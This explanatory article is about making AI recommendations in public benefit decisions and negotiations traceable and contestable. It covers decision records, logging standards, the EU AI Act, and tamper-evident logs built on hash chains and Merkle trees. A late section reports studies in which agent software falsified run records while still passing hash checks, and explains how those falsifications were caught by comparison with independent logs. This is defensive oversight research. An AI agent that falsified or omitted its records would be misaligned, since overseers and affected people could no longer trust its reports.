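# Traceable and contestable AI recommendations in public decisions and negotiation

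## What it means to trace and to contest an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system, such as a score, finding, draft or proposed term, that people use to make a decision or reach an agreement. Public agencies use such outputs to sort benefit claims and visa applications, and negotiators and mediators use them to draft terms. A recommendation is *traceable* if others can establish which inputs, model, instructions and human actions led to it and to the decision that followed. It is *contestable* if a person it affects can challenge it, on stated grounds, before someone who can change it. Both properties matter most when the people affected have reason to doubt whoever runs the system.

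Public authorities commonly use algorithmic decision-making tools. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) cites a 2023 register of 55 such tools in use by UK public authorities. Some systems have been challenged in court. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the case, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

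### One refusal, from payslip to letter

Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit with an income limit of 1,500 a month. She normally earns 1,300, but her March payslip shows 2,100 because it includes overtime pay her employer had owed her since the autumn.

The agency's computer fetches the applicant's March figure from the tax office and records it as her monthly income. Anyone with access to the file could trace the figure to its source and date. The applicant could challenge it as unrepresentative if she knew it was in the file.

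A model then combines the figure with about twenty other facts about her and returns a score of 0.71, its estimate of the probability that she does not qualify. To trace the score, an outsider would need the exact version of the model and some description of the past cases its developers used to build it. A challenger might object that those cases included few people with irregular pay.

When software turns any score above 0.6 into the words "refusal recommended", somebody has chosen that cut-off. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) treat setting such a cut-off as an ethical decision, because it fixes how much risk of error the decider will accept. One can trace who chose the number and on what authority, and can also challenge it, though an appeal about a single claim may be a poor place to do so.

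An official opens the case, sees the recommendation and signs the refusal four minutes later. If the system logs these details, an investigator can find out what the screen showed and whether the official opened the payslips. If the official didn't, the applicant can challenge the refusal on the ground of the official's own failure to look at evidence in the file.

The letter comes last and gives one reason, that her income exceeds the limit. It does not mention a model. She cannot trace anything from it, and she can dispute only that one reason.

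The mistake about March passes through every stage, and a trace is useful to the applicant mainly because she can see from it which stage to contest. Without one, she will probably accuse the official of bad judgment, when the mistake began in a data feed.

### What the two words cover

Traceability came into AI policy from software engineering, where it means being able to link related items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Audit trails for AI extend the idea to behaviour. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced what a system did at a given time. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that it should also cover how and why people created the system. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic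 Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies traceability to datasets, processes and decisions so that those responsible can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries.

A narrower record, covering only the machine, would connect the figure of 2,100 to the score of 0.71. It would leave out who picked the cut-off and what the official did in those four minutes, and those acts are as much a part of the refusal as the score is.

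Even a complete trace does not settle whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that the instruments in the records it studied do not adjudicate what the definitions of traceability promise. The housing agency's file may prove that one month's pay produced the refusal, but someone still has to argue whether that pay ought to count as "income" under the benefit rules, and someone has to rule on it.

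Writers use the word "contestability" more loosely. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) includes challenges from human operators, the people decided about and third parties, through means that range from control over input data to audits. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a much narrower sense, in which contestability means providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They grant that the demand also depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards. Those conditions matter as much to the applicant as the information does, because even a perfect dossier won't help her unless she can put it before someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

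Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with these two, and the housing case separates them fairly well.

**Transparency** concerns openness about the system. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, it means disclosing that AI is in use and helping people understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates. It does not generally include disclosing source code. The agency could publish all of this on a web page and the applicant would still not know about the 2,100. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Disclosure is only nominal if the audience cannot understand or use the information.

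**Explanation** is closer to the individual case. The letter could truthfully say that income weighed most, but it would not reveal that "income" meant one unusual payslip or give the recipient a way to object.

A model's accuracy is measured across many cases. If a model is right for 95 of every 100 applicants, a particular applicant may be one of the other five, and the overall figure gives her no way to show it. Huang and Grote add that developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable, whereas the person who contests a decision has to find the error in it herself, usually as a layperson.

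**Recourse**, in the technical literature, is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. Here it might tell the applicant to apply again when her monthly income falls below 1,500. Freiesleben and colleagues write that recourse assumes the decision is valid, while contestability starts from the possibility that it is wrong. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestation as backward-looking and adversarial. They see contestation as adversarial because an authority that fears liability or a loss of trust may have an incentive to hide its errors. The applicant already earns less than 1,500. If she follows the advice, she loses some months of benefit and the March figure stays in her file.

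### One property without the other

A refusal can be traceable without being contestable. If the agency keeps a complete record, including the tax office feed, the model version and the official's every click, an auditor can replay the refusal from start to finish. But if the law provides no appeal, the applicant can read exactly how a late overtime payment led to the refusal and still be unable to do anything about it.

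A reported Australian plan shows how the power to change a decision can be reduced, no matter how well the decision is recorded. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported that a computer program would generate support plans under the national disability insurance scheme from mid-2026, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The administrative review tribunal would lose its authority to alter a person's plan or reinstate funding.

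In the reverse of the housing case, an appeal panel hears the applicant and has full power to overturn the refusal, but the agency kept only the score and the signature. Nobody at the hearing knows about the 2,100, so she does not think to bring the payslips for the other months. The panel can defer to the score, or set it aside and decide afresh from what she tells it. Deciding afresh may well get her the benefit, but it will not reveal that the same data feed misread the income of other applicants, who never appealed.

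### Machines that decide and machines that advise

Butler distinguishes *autonomous* decision-making systems, in which an algorithm makes the decision with no further human intervention, from *augmented* ones, in which a person reviews an algorithm's output and acts on it. The housing refusal is an augmented decision. The law often attaches different protections to each kind. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the UK's specific data protection safeguards for solely automated decisions do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

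Having a human make the decision gives a challenger somebody to talk to, but Huang and Grote, who confine their own analysis to full automation, note that it also complicates the challenge. The official may misuse a good prediction from the model or may have made up for a bad one, so a challenger who proves the model wrong has not yet proved the decision wrong.

It is also unclear how much the official really decides. Butler lists several pressures: automation bias (an unconscious leaning towards whatever the machine recommends), lack of time, poor understanding of the tool's limits, and a lack of other evidence with which to dispute the recommendation. Any of these could explain the four-minute signature.

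In Australian aged care, the rules limit human discretion. An assessor enters information about an older person's health and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns a funding classification. Formally, an official called the assessment delegate sets the classification by the method the rules prescribe, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Yet Aged Care Guide reports that the assessor cannot change the classification, even when clinical judgment contradicts it. Guidance from May 2025 had allowed assessors to adjust results, according to HelloCare (2025), but the option was removed before the tool went live. The department insists that the tool is a rule-based process and not AI, but this distinction matters little to an older person with the wrong classification, because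 the problem is the assessor's lack of discretion.

Aged Care Guide counts 989 requests for review since the aged care assessment tool became mandatory in November 2025. The count shows that many people disagree with their results, but not how many of them are right. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and review when the Commonwealth Ombudsman decided to investigate. A signature on a decision is weak evidence that a person made it.

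### What distrust adds

So far we have assumed that the housing agency is careless at worst. In a low-trust setting, one party doubts the honesty or neutrality of those who run the AI, keep the record or review the challenge. These are separate doubts, and resolving one may not help with the others.

The applicant may doubt the record itself, for example because she suspects that someone altered the income field after she complained. A tamper-evident record, built so that any later change shows, would help, as would a copy held by an outsider. Further explanations from the agency would not, because they come from the party she suspects.

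Someone contesting a recommendation may accept the record of how it was made but doubt the model. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to moderate the grades that schools had assessed after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It lowered 39% of them based on each school's past performance. Small classes were exempt, and Butler notes that they correlated strongly with fee-paying schools. Even a perfect log of each pupil's result would not have removed this advantage. The remedy is to have outsiders test the model, for example by comparing how often it wrongly refuses members of different groups, and to disclose who made the design choices. Sometimes the share of cases flagged is enough to raise suspicion. When the Home Office asked the exam provider ETS to look for cheating in an English test for student visas, ETS's voice-recognition algorithm flagged 97% of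 58,000 results, and the Home Office withdrew thousands of visas on that basis. Butler calls that share implausibly high.

She may also doubt the reviewer. Part of the objection to the Australian disability plans, in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, was that the tribunal could only trigger a reassessment by the original decision-maker. No technical measure can resolve that complaint, which requires a reviewer outside the agency's chain of command who can change the result.

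Tamper-evident logs and independent tribunals cannot replace each other. A log can reliably record a biased model's recommendations, but it does not correct the bias. An independent tribunal acting in good faith can still reach the wrong decision if someone has altered the file it reviews.

### A citizen and an agency, two negotiators

All three doubts also arise in negotiation, but public decisions involve a different relationship between the parties. The housing applicant cannot walk away and deal with another agency. The agency holds her data, chooses the model, keeps the record and prevails unless somebody above it intervenes. But there is usually a court or an ombudsman above it, and a body of law that binds both sides. Most proposals to help citizens therefore try to make the stronger party open its files and answer for them.

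Suppose instead that two provinces share a river and use an AI mediator, a system that proposes statements, trade-offs or terms to parties who disagree. It suggests that the upstream province take 55% of the water in dry years. Either province can reject the figure without giving a reason, so in one sense contesting it is easy, but doing so leaves them deadlocked. And if the downstream province believes the mediator is biased towards its neighbour, there may be no authority over both provinces that can settle the question.

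A detailed record is also riskier in a negotiation. Each province may have told the mediator in confidence the smallest share it would accept, and a full trace of how the system arrived at 55% could reveal that number to the other side. Revealing even one such detail can do a negotiator serious harm, whereas the applicant benefits from almost every detail added to the record. The provinces would have to agree beforehand who keeps the record, how much of it each may see, who tests the model, and who hears complaints.

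### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people hold. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving it. An agency can have either without the other.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses legitimacy, the belief among people subject to power that others exercise it rightfully. Legitimacy is related to trust but distinct from it, and like trust, it does not always match merit. Abiri argues that good performance does not guarantee acceptance, and that even accurate outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted. Perceived legitimacy can also increase without merit. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang on respondents in China, where the bare forms of legality, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship. Signs of fair procedure, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger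 effect.

This makes it harder to judge a log or an appeal by how people feel about it. If trust in the housing agency rises after it introduces an appeal form, the form may be working, or it may merely look official. A fall in trust is not always a failure either. Abiri notes that disclosure can lower trust when it exposes dysfunction with no path to improvement. An applicant who finally sees the 2,100 in her file will justifiably trust the agency less.

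## What the record of an AI-assisted decision must contain

The housing agency may have thousands of lines of log data about the applicant it refused but no usable account of the refusal. A log is an automatic, time-stamped list of system events. A decision record is the stored account of one decision, including the rule someone applied and their authority to apply it. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but less often keep the step that connects them.

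Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the material it refers to can explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong, because it lets someone who was not there find the mistake.

### A sample record

A sufficient record of the housing refusal might look like this (the details are invented). The right-hand column gives a challenge the applicant could base on each entry, if the facts supported it.

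| Field | Entry | Challenge it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the applicant qualify for housing benefit from 1 April 2026? | The agency decided a different question from the one she raised. |
| Inputs and origin | Monthly income 2,100, from the tax office feed, March only, received 2 April. Twenty other facts, listed with their sources. | March was not a typical month. |
| Model version | Eligibility model 3.2, in use since 1 February. | This version does badly on irregular pay. |
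| Instructions | Estimate the probability that the applicant does not qualify. Above 0.6, display "refusal recommended". Head of benefits set the cut-off on 14 January. | The head of benefits had no power to set the cut-off. |
| Output | 0.71, "refusal recommended". | The same inputs give a different score. |
| Rule applied | Income limit of 1,500 a month. Latest month taken as monthly income. | The benefit rules call for an average. |
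| What the official saw and did | Saw the score, the recommendation and the income figure. Did not open the payslips. Changed nothing. | The official ignored evidence in the file. |
| Authority | Officer 417, with delegated power to decide housing claims. | The delegation had lapsed. |
| Time | Opened 10:38, signed 10:42, record created 10:42, 9 April 2026. | The official had no time to consider the case. |
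| Limits and conditions | Does not establish her usual income. Depends on March being typical. | The condition does not hold. |
| Route | Review by a second officer within one month, then appeal to the tribunal. | She can send her objection to someone able to act on it. |

Her strongest argument comes from reading two entries together. The input entry shows that 2,100 was one month's pay, and the rule entry shows that the agency treated that month's pay as her monthly income. If the record held only "income: 2,100", she might go to the tax office, which would find nothing to correct because her employer did pay her 2,100 in March.

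The instructions are short here because the model only produces a score. For a chatbot, the entry would have to include the agency's standing instructions, the official's prompt and any documents the system retrieved. A chatbot's answer can change with how a question is worded, so someone who has only the answer cannot tell whether the official asked the right question.

Brandes treats a model's output as evidence and asks for a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. Without that separation, a line such as "the system scored her 0.71" can be mistaken for a decision, even though nobody made one.

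Most of the other entries follow Brandes's ten questions, which apply to any decision record, with or without AI. Brandes justifies each question with a removal test, which leaves one answer out of an otherwise complete record and checks whether a reader can still do all four things. If the inputs are missing, for example, nobody can explain the refusal, repeat it or dispute its facts. If the route is missing, the reader can do everything except challenge it. The test is an argument, and no experiment has yet shown that people who receive such a record challenge decisions more successfully.

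### A format that software can fill in

Officials will not type out eleven entries for every claim, so the software has to produce most of the record. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format with six groups of fields: inputs and context, logic, links to other systems, quality indicators such as the model's confidence, any human override, and time. The time group includes a cryptographic link to the previous record, which helps expose later alteration.

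Only ten fields are compulsory:

- the version of the format
- an identifier for the decision
- the type of decision
- the type of logic
- the output
- whether a human overrode it
- the time
- a sequence number
- the cryptographic link
- the level of detail

The minimal version need not include the applicant's income, so a valid record of her refusal could leave out the one fact she needs. Solozobov designed this version, of roughly 200 to 500 bytes, for systems such as fraud filters that decide too fast to log everything. The full version, of 5 to 20 kilobytes, is reserved for high-stakes or anomalous decisions. A benefits office works slowly enough to keep the full version for every decision.

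The rules on human involvement also leave a gap. If an official overrides the model, the format requires the original output, the new one, the time, the official's role and a reason. But the housing official accepted the recommendation, so the format requires a name and a reason only if the agency classifies the refusal as a human decision rather than as the model's output with no override. Either way, the format has no field for what the official looked at, which the applicant would need in order to show that nobody opened her payslips.

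A chatbot's prompt has no separate field either, though an agency could choose to store it as one of the inputs.

To protect privacy, Solozobov recommends storing personal data as hashes, which are short codes computed from the original data. Anyone who has the original data can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can read the data directly from the hash. This protects the applicant if the record leaks, but she can't read her own data in the record either, unless the agency keeps a readable copy elsewhere and lets her see it.

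For machine-learning models, the format can record the inputs and outputs, but not how the model got from one to the other. The applicant could use such a record to show that the model received an unrepresentative figure, but she would have to rerun the model or examine it some other way to show how much that figure changed the score.

### Records that pass every check

Software can check whether a record has the required structure, but this is a weak test. Brandes, who had also written the record format, emptied every field of one record as far as the format allowed. The record still passed validation, although all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Stricter checks can catch blank fields but not boilerplate. The format's five example records had identical text on how to challenge the decision, though one concerned a disputed data label and another the admission of a piece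 of software.

Real records have the same weakness. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content, and platforms send these statements to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of them, each from a different platform. In 18, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, though the form has a field for this. One platform had typed the French word for "empty" into the compulsory field for the facts. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the proportions are rough, but they suggest that making a field compulsory is not enough to get an answer.

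None of the 25 statements explained how to challenge the decision. This is partly by design, because the database has no field for that information, which the law requires the platform to include in the statement it sends the user. A public record that suits researchers can therefore be useless to the person whose content the platform removed.

A false record is harder to detect than an empty one. Brandes rewrote one record so that a split vote among reviewers became unanimous, and the false version passed every check. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker had not written would expose it. The worry is realistic, because Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described co-workers adjusting or falsifying records.

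Another of Brandes's test records accurately described a mistake. A system had applied a rule for changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began, and flagged a change made before the trial started. The automatic checks missed this too, but anyone who compared the rule with the dates in the record could see that the flag was wrong. The housing applicant is in a similar position if the agency truthfully records that it treated March as typical.

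The timing of the record also matters. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones. If the housing agency wrote its record in June, after the applicant complained, a reader could not tell an accurate account from a rationalisation. Brandes's software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but it cannot verify the timestamps.

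### Why a log can meet a duty and still not answer a legal question

Even an accurate and complete log may not let a tribunal determine whether an official could have departed from an AI recommendation. For example, a log that records a recommendation at 10:38 and a signature at 10:42 could come from an agency where officials can change the result or from one where they cannot. Aged Care Guide reported that Australian aged care assessors had no power to change the result.

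Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, generalises this reasoning into a criterion for answering yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled system. The record needs labels that connect the events to the relevant legal category, and the relationship between events on which the answer depends. A bare log might show that a system sent a message at 10:14 and had permission to send it, but it would not show whether the contents were legally protected or whether the recipient was outside the organisation.

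The same applies to authority. The log shows that officer 417 signed, but to establish that the signature was valid, the record must also show who delegated the power, what it covered, and that nobody had withdrawn it by 10:42 on 9 April. Additional log entries do not help unless they cover the delegation.

This criterion is arguably close to a truism, since a record cannot prove a fact that it lacks the information to settle. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if records in use already held these labels and relationships. Whether they do is an empirical question. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer legal questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results. A more practical objection is that tribunals can look beyond the logs by asking for the delegation document or questioning the official. They can, but someone must then find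 the missing link, and a benefit claimant without a lawyer is badly placed to do so.

The criterion is only a minimum, since a record can have all the right labels and still be false. The criterion also doesn't cover questions about fairness or discrimination, which concern patterns across many decisions. The applicant could use her own record to show that the agency misread her income, but she would need other people's records to show that it regularly misreads irregular pay.

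### When several AI agents share the decision

Suppose the agency replaces its single model with several AI agents. One fetches income data, one reads payslips, one checks the benefit rules, and a coordinating agent assigns these tasks and assembles a recommendation. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that most decision records assume a single moment of decision, and that such a system breaks this assumption.

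The evidence is scattered as well. Each agent may keep its own log in its own format, perhaps without a shared case number, and discard its instructions when its task ends. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the coordinating agent has nominal authority over the result but little information about how the others reached their findings. The payslip agent controls its own step but has no information about the rest of the case.

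Solozobov rates how many of the six groups of fields each kind of system fills from material it already produces. Rule-based software fills five, a mixture of rules and machine learning fills three, machine learning with a human reviewer fills one, and a multi-agent system fills none. These are one author's judgments about typical designs, and extra logging can fill more of the groups. The ranking is still informative because it does not simply follow the degree of automation. Explicit rules leave better records than a human reviewer who is not required to record reasons.

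The remedy Solozobov proposes is for every agent to record:

- the task it received and the limits of its authority
- the policy it consulted and the constraints it checked
- why it chose a particular tool or passed work to another agent
- what it delegated and what it produced

Shared identifiers would link these entries into one account. The entries need not include the model's private reasoning. An agent's stated reasons may be a rationalization it produced afterwards, so Solozobov wants them tied to checks that conventional software carries out. If the payslip agent is a commercial service, the agency can log what it sent and what came back, but it cannot make the vendor reveal the rest.

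The connections between agents matter because a breach can arise from steps that are each permitted. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. There is a breach only if information from the documents reaches the messages. A log that lists the reading and the sending as separate, authorised events does not show whether this happened.

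Even a complete, ordered list of steps may not show which agent caused the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps, two of which do not affect the outcome. The other two are a retrieval step, which sets *a* to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an executing step, which then sets *b* to the same value as *a* nine times in ten and to the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is *y* = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

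Testing a step by changing it, replaying the rest and comparing the outcomes can make an idle step look as important as a decisive one if the later steps draw fresh random numbers. For example, in one run *a* and *b* were both 1, so *y* was 1. If an investigator changes an idle step that comes before the retrieval, the retrieval draws a new *a*, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Changing the retrieval itself, which is the decisive step, also gives an average of 0.5.

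Replaying the later steps with their original random numbers removes that illusion, because the idle steps then show an effect of exactly zero. But the retrieval sometimes shows zero too. When the executing step reverses the value, as happens on about one run in ten, *b* = 1 − *a*, so *y* = 0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5, whatever the retrieval found. An investigator who saw the zero might clear a step that did contribute to the outcome.

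To tell these cases apart, the record must preserve the source of the random numbers for each step. Mahale notes that this adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but that nobody can do it afterwards. A faithful replay also requires the exact versions of the model and its supporting software, and the outside data as each tool read it at the time. Mahale has checked the method only on artificial examples, and no provider has yet tried to meet the full specification.

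"Caused" also has more than one sensible meaning. An earlier method by Shah identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's identifies the step whose own action made the difference. The two methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs of the artificial chain. An agency that blames the payslip agent for a refusal should therefore explain which meaning it used.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

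Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those used to assess eligibility for public benefits, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system.

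These purposes concern how the system behaves as a whole, so a log can serve them without containing an explanation of any one decision. Mahale points out that Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The provider of a benefits model chooses what detail to record. In the paper on the schema, Solozobov also interprets Article 12 as requiring tamper resistance, but the passages quoted there require only that events be recorded automatically for the purposes above.

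Six months is a short time to keep a log that a person may need to contest a decision. If the applicant learns in December how the agency calculated her income in April, the agency may already have deleted the log, unless another law required keeping it. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system in general, for ten years.

The duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system already in service by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An agency that leaves its present model unchanged could therefore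 have no duty under the Act to keep a log until August 2030.

Other parts of the Act were not postponed. Mahale observes that a right to an explanation of certain decisions and a duty on providers to investigate serious incidents have applied since August 2026. People can therefore demand answers more than a year before anyone has to keep the logs that might contain them.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, only to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", and did not spell out what a log must contain. Mahale calls the arrangement circular, because the Act leaves the details to the standard and the request for the standard refers back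 to the Act.

The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and was open to public enquiry until 20 August 2026. Its table of contents follows Article 12 closely, with headings for events that indicate hazards, substantial modifications, and matters for the provider or deployer to monitor. Only the part on remote biometric identification has headings for input data and for the people who review a result. The detailed requirements may go further than the headings suggest.

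The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, whose scope covers common requirements for logging events and an information model to organise them. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage in June 2026 and that neither standard was finished. Mahale, writing in September, found no reference in the Official Journal to any harmonised standard under the Act. For now, an agency that wants records its applicants can use will have to specify the fields itself, preferably in its contract with the vendor, because some of the information cannot be recovered later.

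### Two cases

On 7 May 2026, a US federal court decided a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants. Government staff had asked ChatGPT whether grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the prompt and answers survived and became evidence. Much of the useful record was in spreadsheets.

The prompt and the answer alone let a grant recipient challenge the decision in several ways. The recipient can ask whether the prompt defined the category and whether the category had anything to do with the lawful grounds for ending a grant. The recipient can also check ChatGPT's description against the actual project. It matters that the original answers survived, because ChatGPT might answer the same question differently a year later, and the government could reply that the new answer proved nothing about the old one.

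A spreadsheet of prompts and answers does not show who made the final decision, what authority that person had, or whether they read anything besides ChatGPT's reply. A court has to establish these facts from emails, official documents and testimony. The grant recipients could obtain such material through their lawsuit, but someone with a small benefit claim usually has no lawsuit through which to get it.

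In the West Midlands Police case, the origin of an input was missing. Before Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham in November 2025, the force advised on whether to ban the Israeli club's fans. Its advice cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had generated the false reference. Parliament was initially told that the force had not used AI.

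Anyone with a list of fixtures could have shown that the match was fictional, but the list would not have shown how the match got into the advice or whether other claims had come from the same source. An entry such as "Copilot answer, prompt attached, not checked against fixtures" would have warned the people who relied on the advice and given the force something to consult before it answered Parliament.

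A log of Copilot sessions would have been only a partial substitute. It could show that an officer received an answer containing the match, but not that the answer was the source of a sentence in the advice. Someone would still have to establish that link, which is the kind Janssen's criterion requires. The link is easiest to record when the officer copies the text. The officer would have to record it, because a general-purpose assistant on an office computer is outside any formal decision system, and a format like Solozobov's records nothing about a tool that nobody has connected to it.

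## Records and model runs that an opponent can check

In June the housing applicant complains that nobody looked at her payslips. The agency produces its record of the refusal, which now has an entry for officer 417 opening them at 10:39. She suspects that somebody added the entry after she complained. The agency controls the database and may lose the case if the entry is false.

Cryptographic methods can let a person contesting a decision, or someone acting for them, check the agency's record without having to trust the agency. Related methods, known as verifiable inference, let an outsider check that a stated model produced a given output from a given input. Both have large gaps, the most serious being that nobody can check an entry the agency never made.

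### Making later changes visible

Hashes can protect personal data in a record, and they can also reveal changes to it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same hash. If the agency had sent the ombudsman a hash of its record on 9 April, the ombudsman could now hash the June version and compare the two. Different hashes would mean that someone had changed the record.

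The April hash would be a commitment, a short value that fixes data now and lets the data's owner reveal it later and prove that it hasn't changed. Hashing alone does not hide data that is easy to guess. Someone who had the hash of the applicant's monthly income could hash every figure from 0 to 5,000 until one matched. The owner therefore normally adds a long random number to the data before hashing, and reveals both later.

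Sending away a separate hash for every record is clumsy, so engineers link records into a hash chain. They compute each entry's hash from its own content and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and ‖ stands for joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing entry 500 changes its hash, and therefore the hash of every later entry, so the latest hash fixes the whole history.

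A chain kept only inside the agency gives little protection, though. An employee with enough access can change entry 500 and quickly recompute all the later hashes. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid chain, which *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) calls the truncation attack. An outsider can expose either change only if they already hold a hash from before it. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, an outside service timestamps regular checkpoints of the log. If that service is a qualified provider under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the checkpoint is legally presumed to be intact, which also helps an honest agency facing a false accusation.

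### Proving that one entry is in the log

To confirm one old entry in a chain, a checker has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree shortens this work. Suppose a log has four entries. The agency hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which it publishes.

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the agency hands over that entry and two hashes, A and CD. The checker hashes the entry to get B, combines it with A to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the result with the published root.

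Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind for AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes (14 hashes) at 10,000 entries. The agency could print such a proof on the refusal letter as a QR code, and the applicant could check it without seeing anyone else's file.

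A similar list of hashes, called a consistency proof, shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. If an outside monitor checks a new proof every day, the agency can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones unnoticed.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one root to the applicant and another to the auditor. Each log would pass every check on its own. People who rely on the log can catch this only by comparing the roots they received, which is a good reason to publish the root widely. Zhang's software does not yet make that comparison. It also does not protect against anyone with full control of the computer, including an accused agency that runs the log on its own machines. Such an operator can stop the program, edit the storage and rebuild the tree.

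### Intact logs with missing entries

A log can pass all these checks and still be false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the software that runs AI coding agents. This software passes messages between a model and its tools, and it also writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to one such program and made it falsify its record while it ran. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the program had falsified each record before hashing it.

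People and AI models often miss alterations to a record, even when asked to look for them. Researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to spot the changes. The model that best distinguished altered from unaltered copies flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the unaltered ones. People, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

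A second record, kept outside the program, worked much better. The team logged everything that passed between the program and the model, along with every process the program started. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also revealed unplanned omissions by SWE-agent, a widely used program, which had dropped some of the model's actions from its record in 19 of 28 runs.

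None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their tests covered coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a benefits office. The team also kept the second record itself, and an agency that controlled both records could falsify both. A copy held by another party reduces that risk, and in these tests the model provider's copies of 708 calls matched the second record exactly.

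*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a claim about records is easier to refute than to prove. Suppose the agency claims that an official opens the payslips before every refusal, and a different organisation runs the system that stores them. One refusal with no matching access in that organisation's complete log refutes the claim. The agency's own log can never prove it, however many entries it has, because the log would look the same if the agency had left out a refusal that broke the rule. To prove the claim, the agency needs an independent record that would show every violation.

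Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The gateway's record does not show who sent the fourth, because other people could use the same account.

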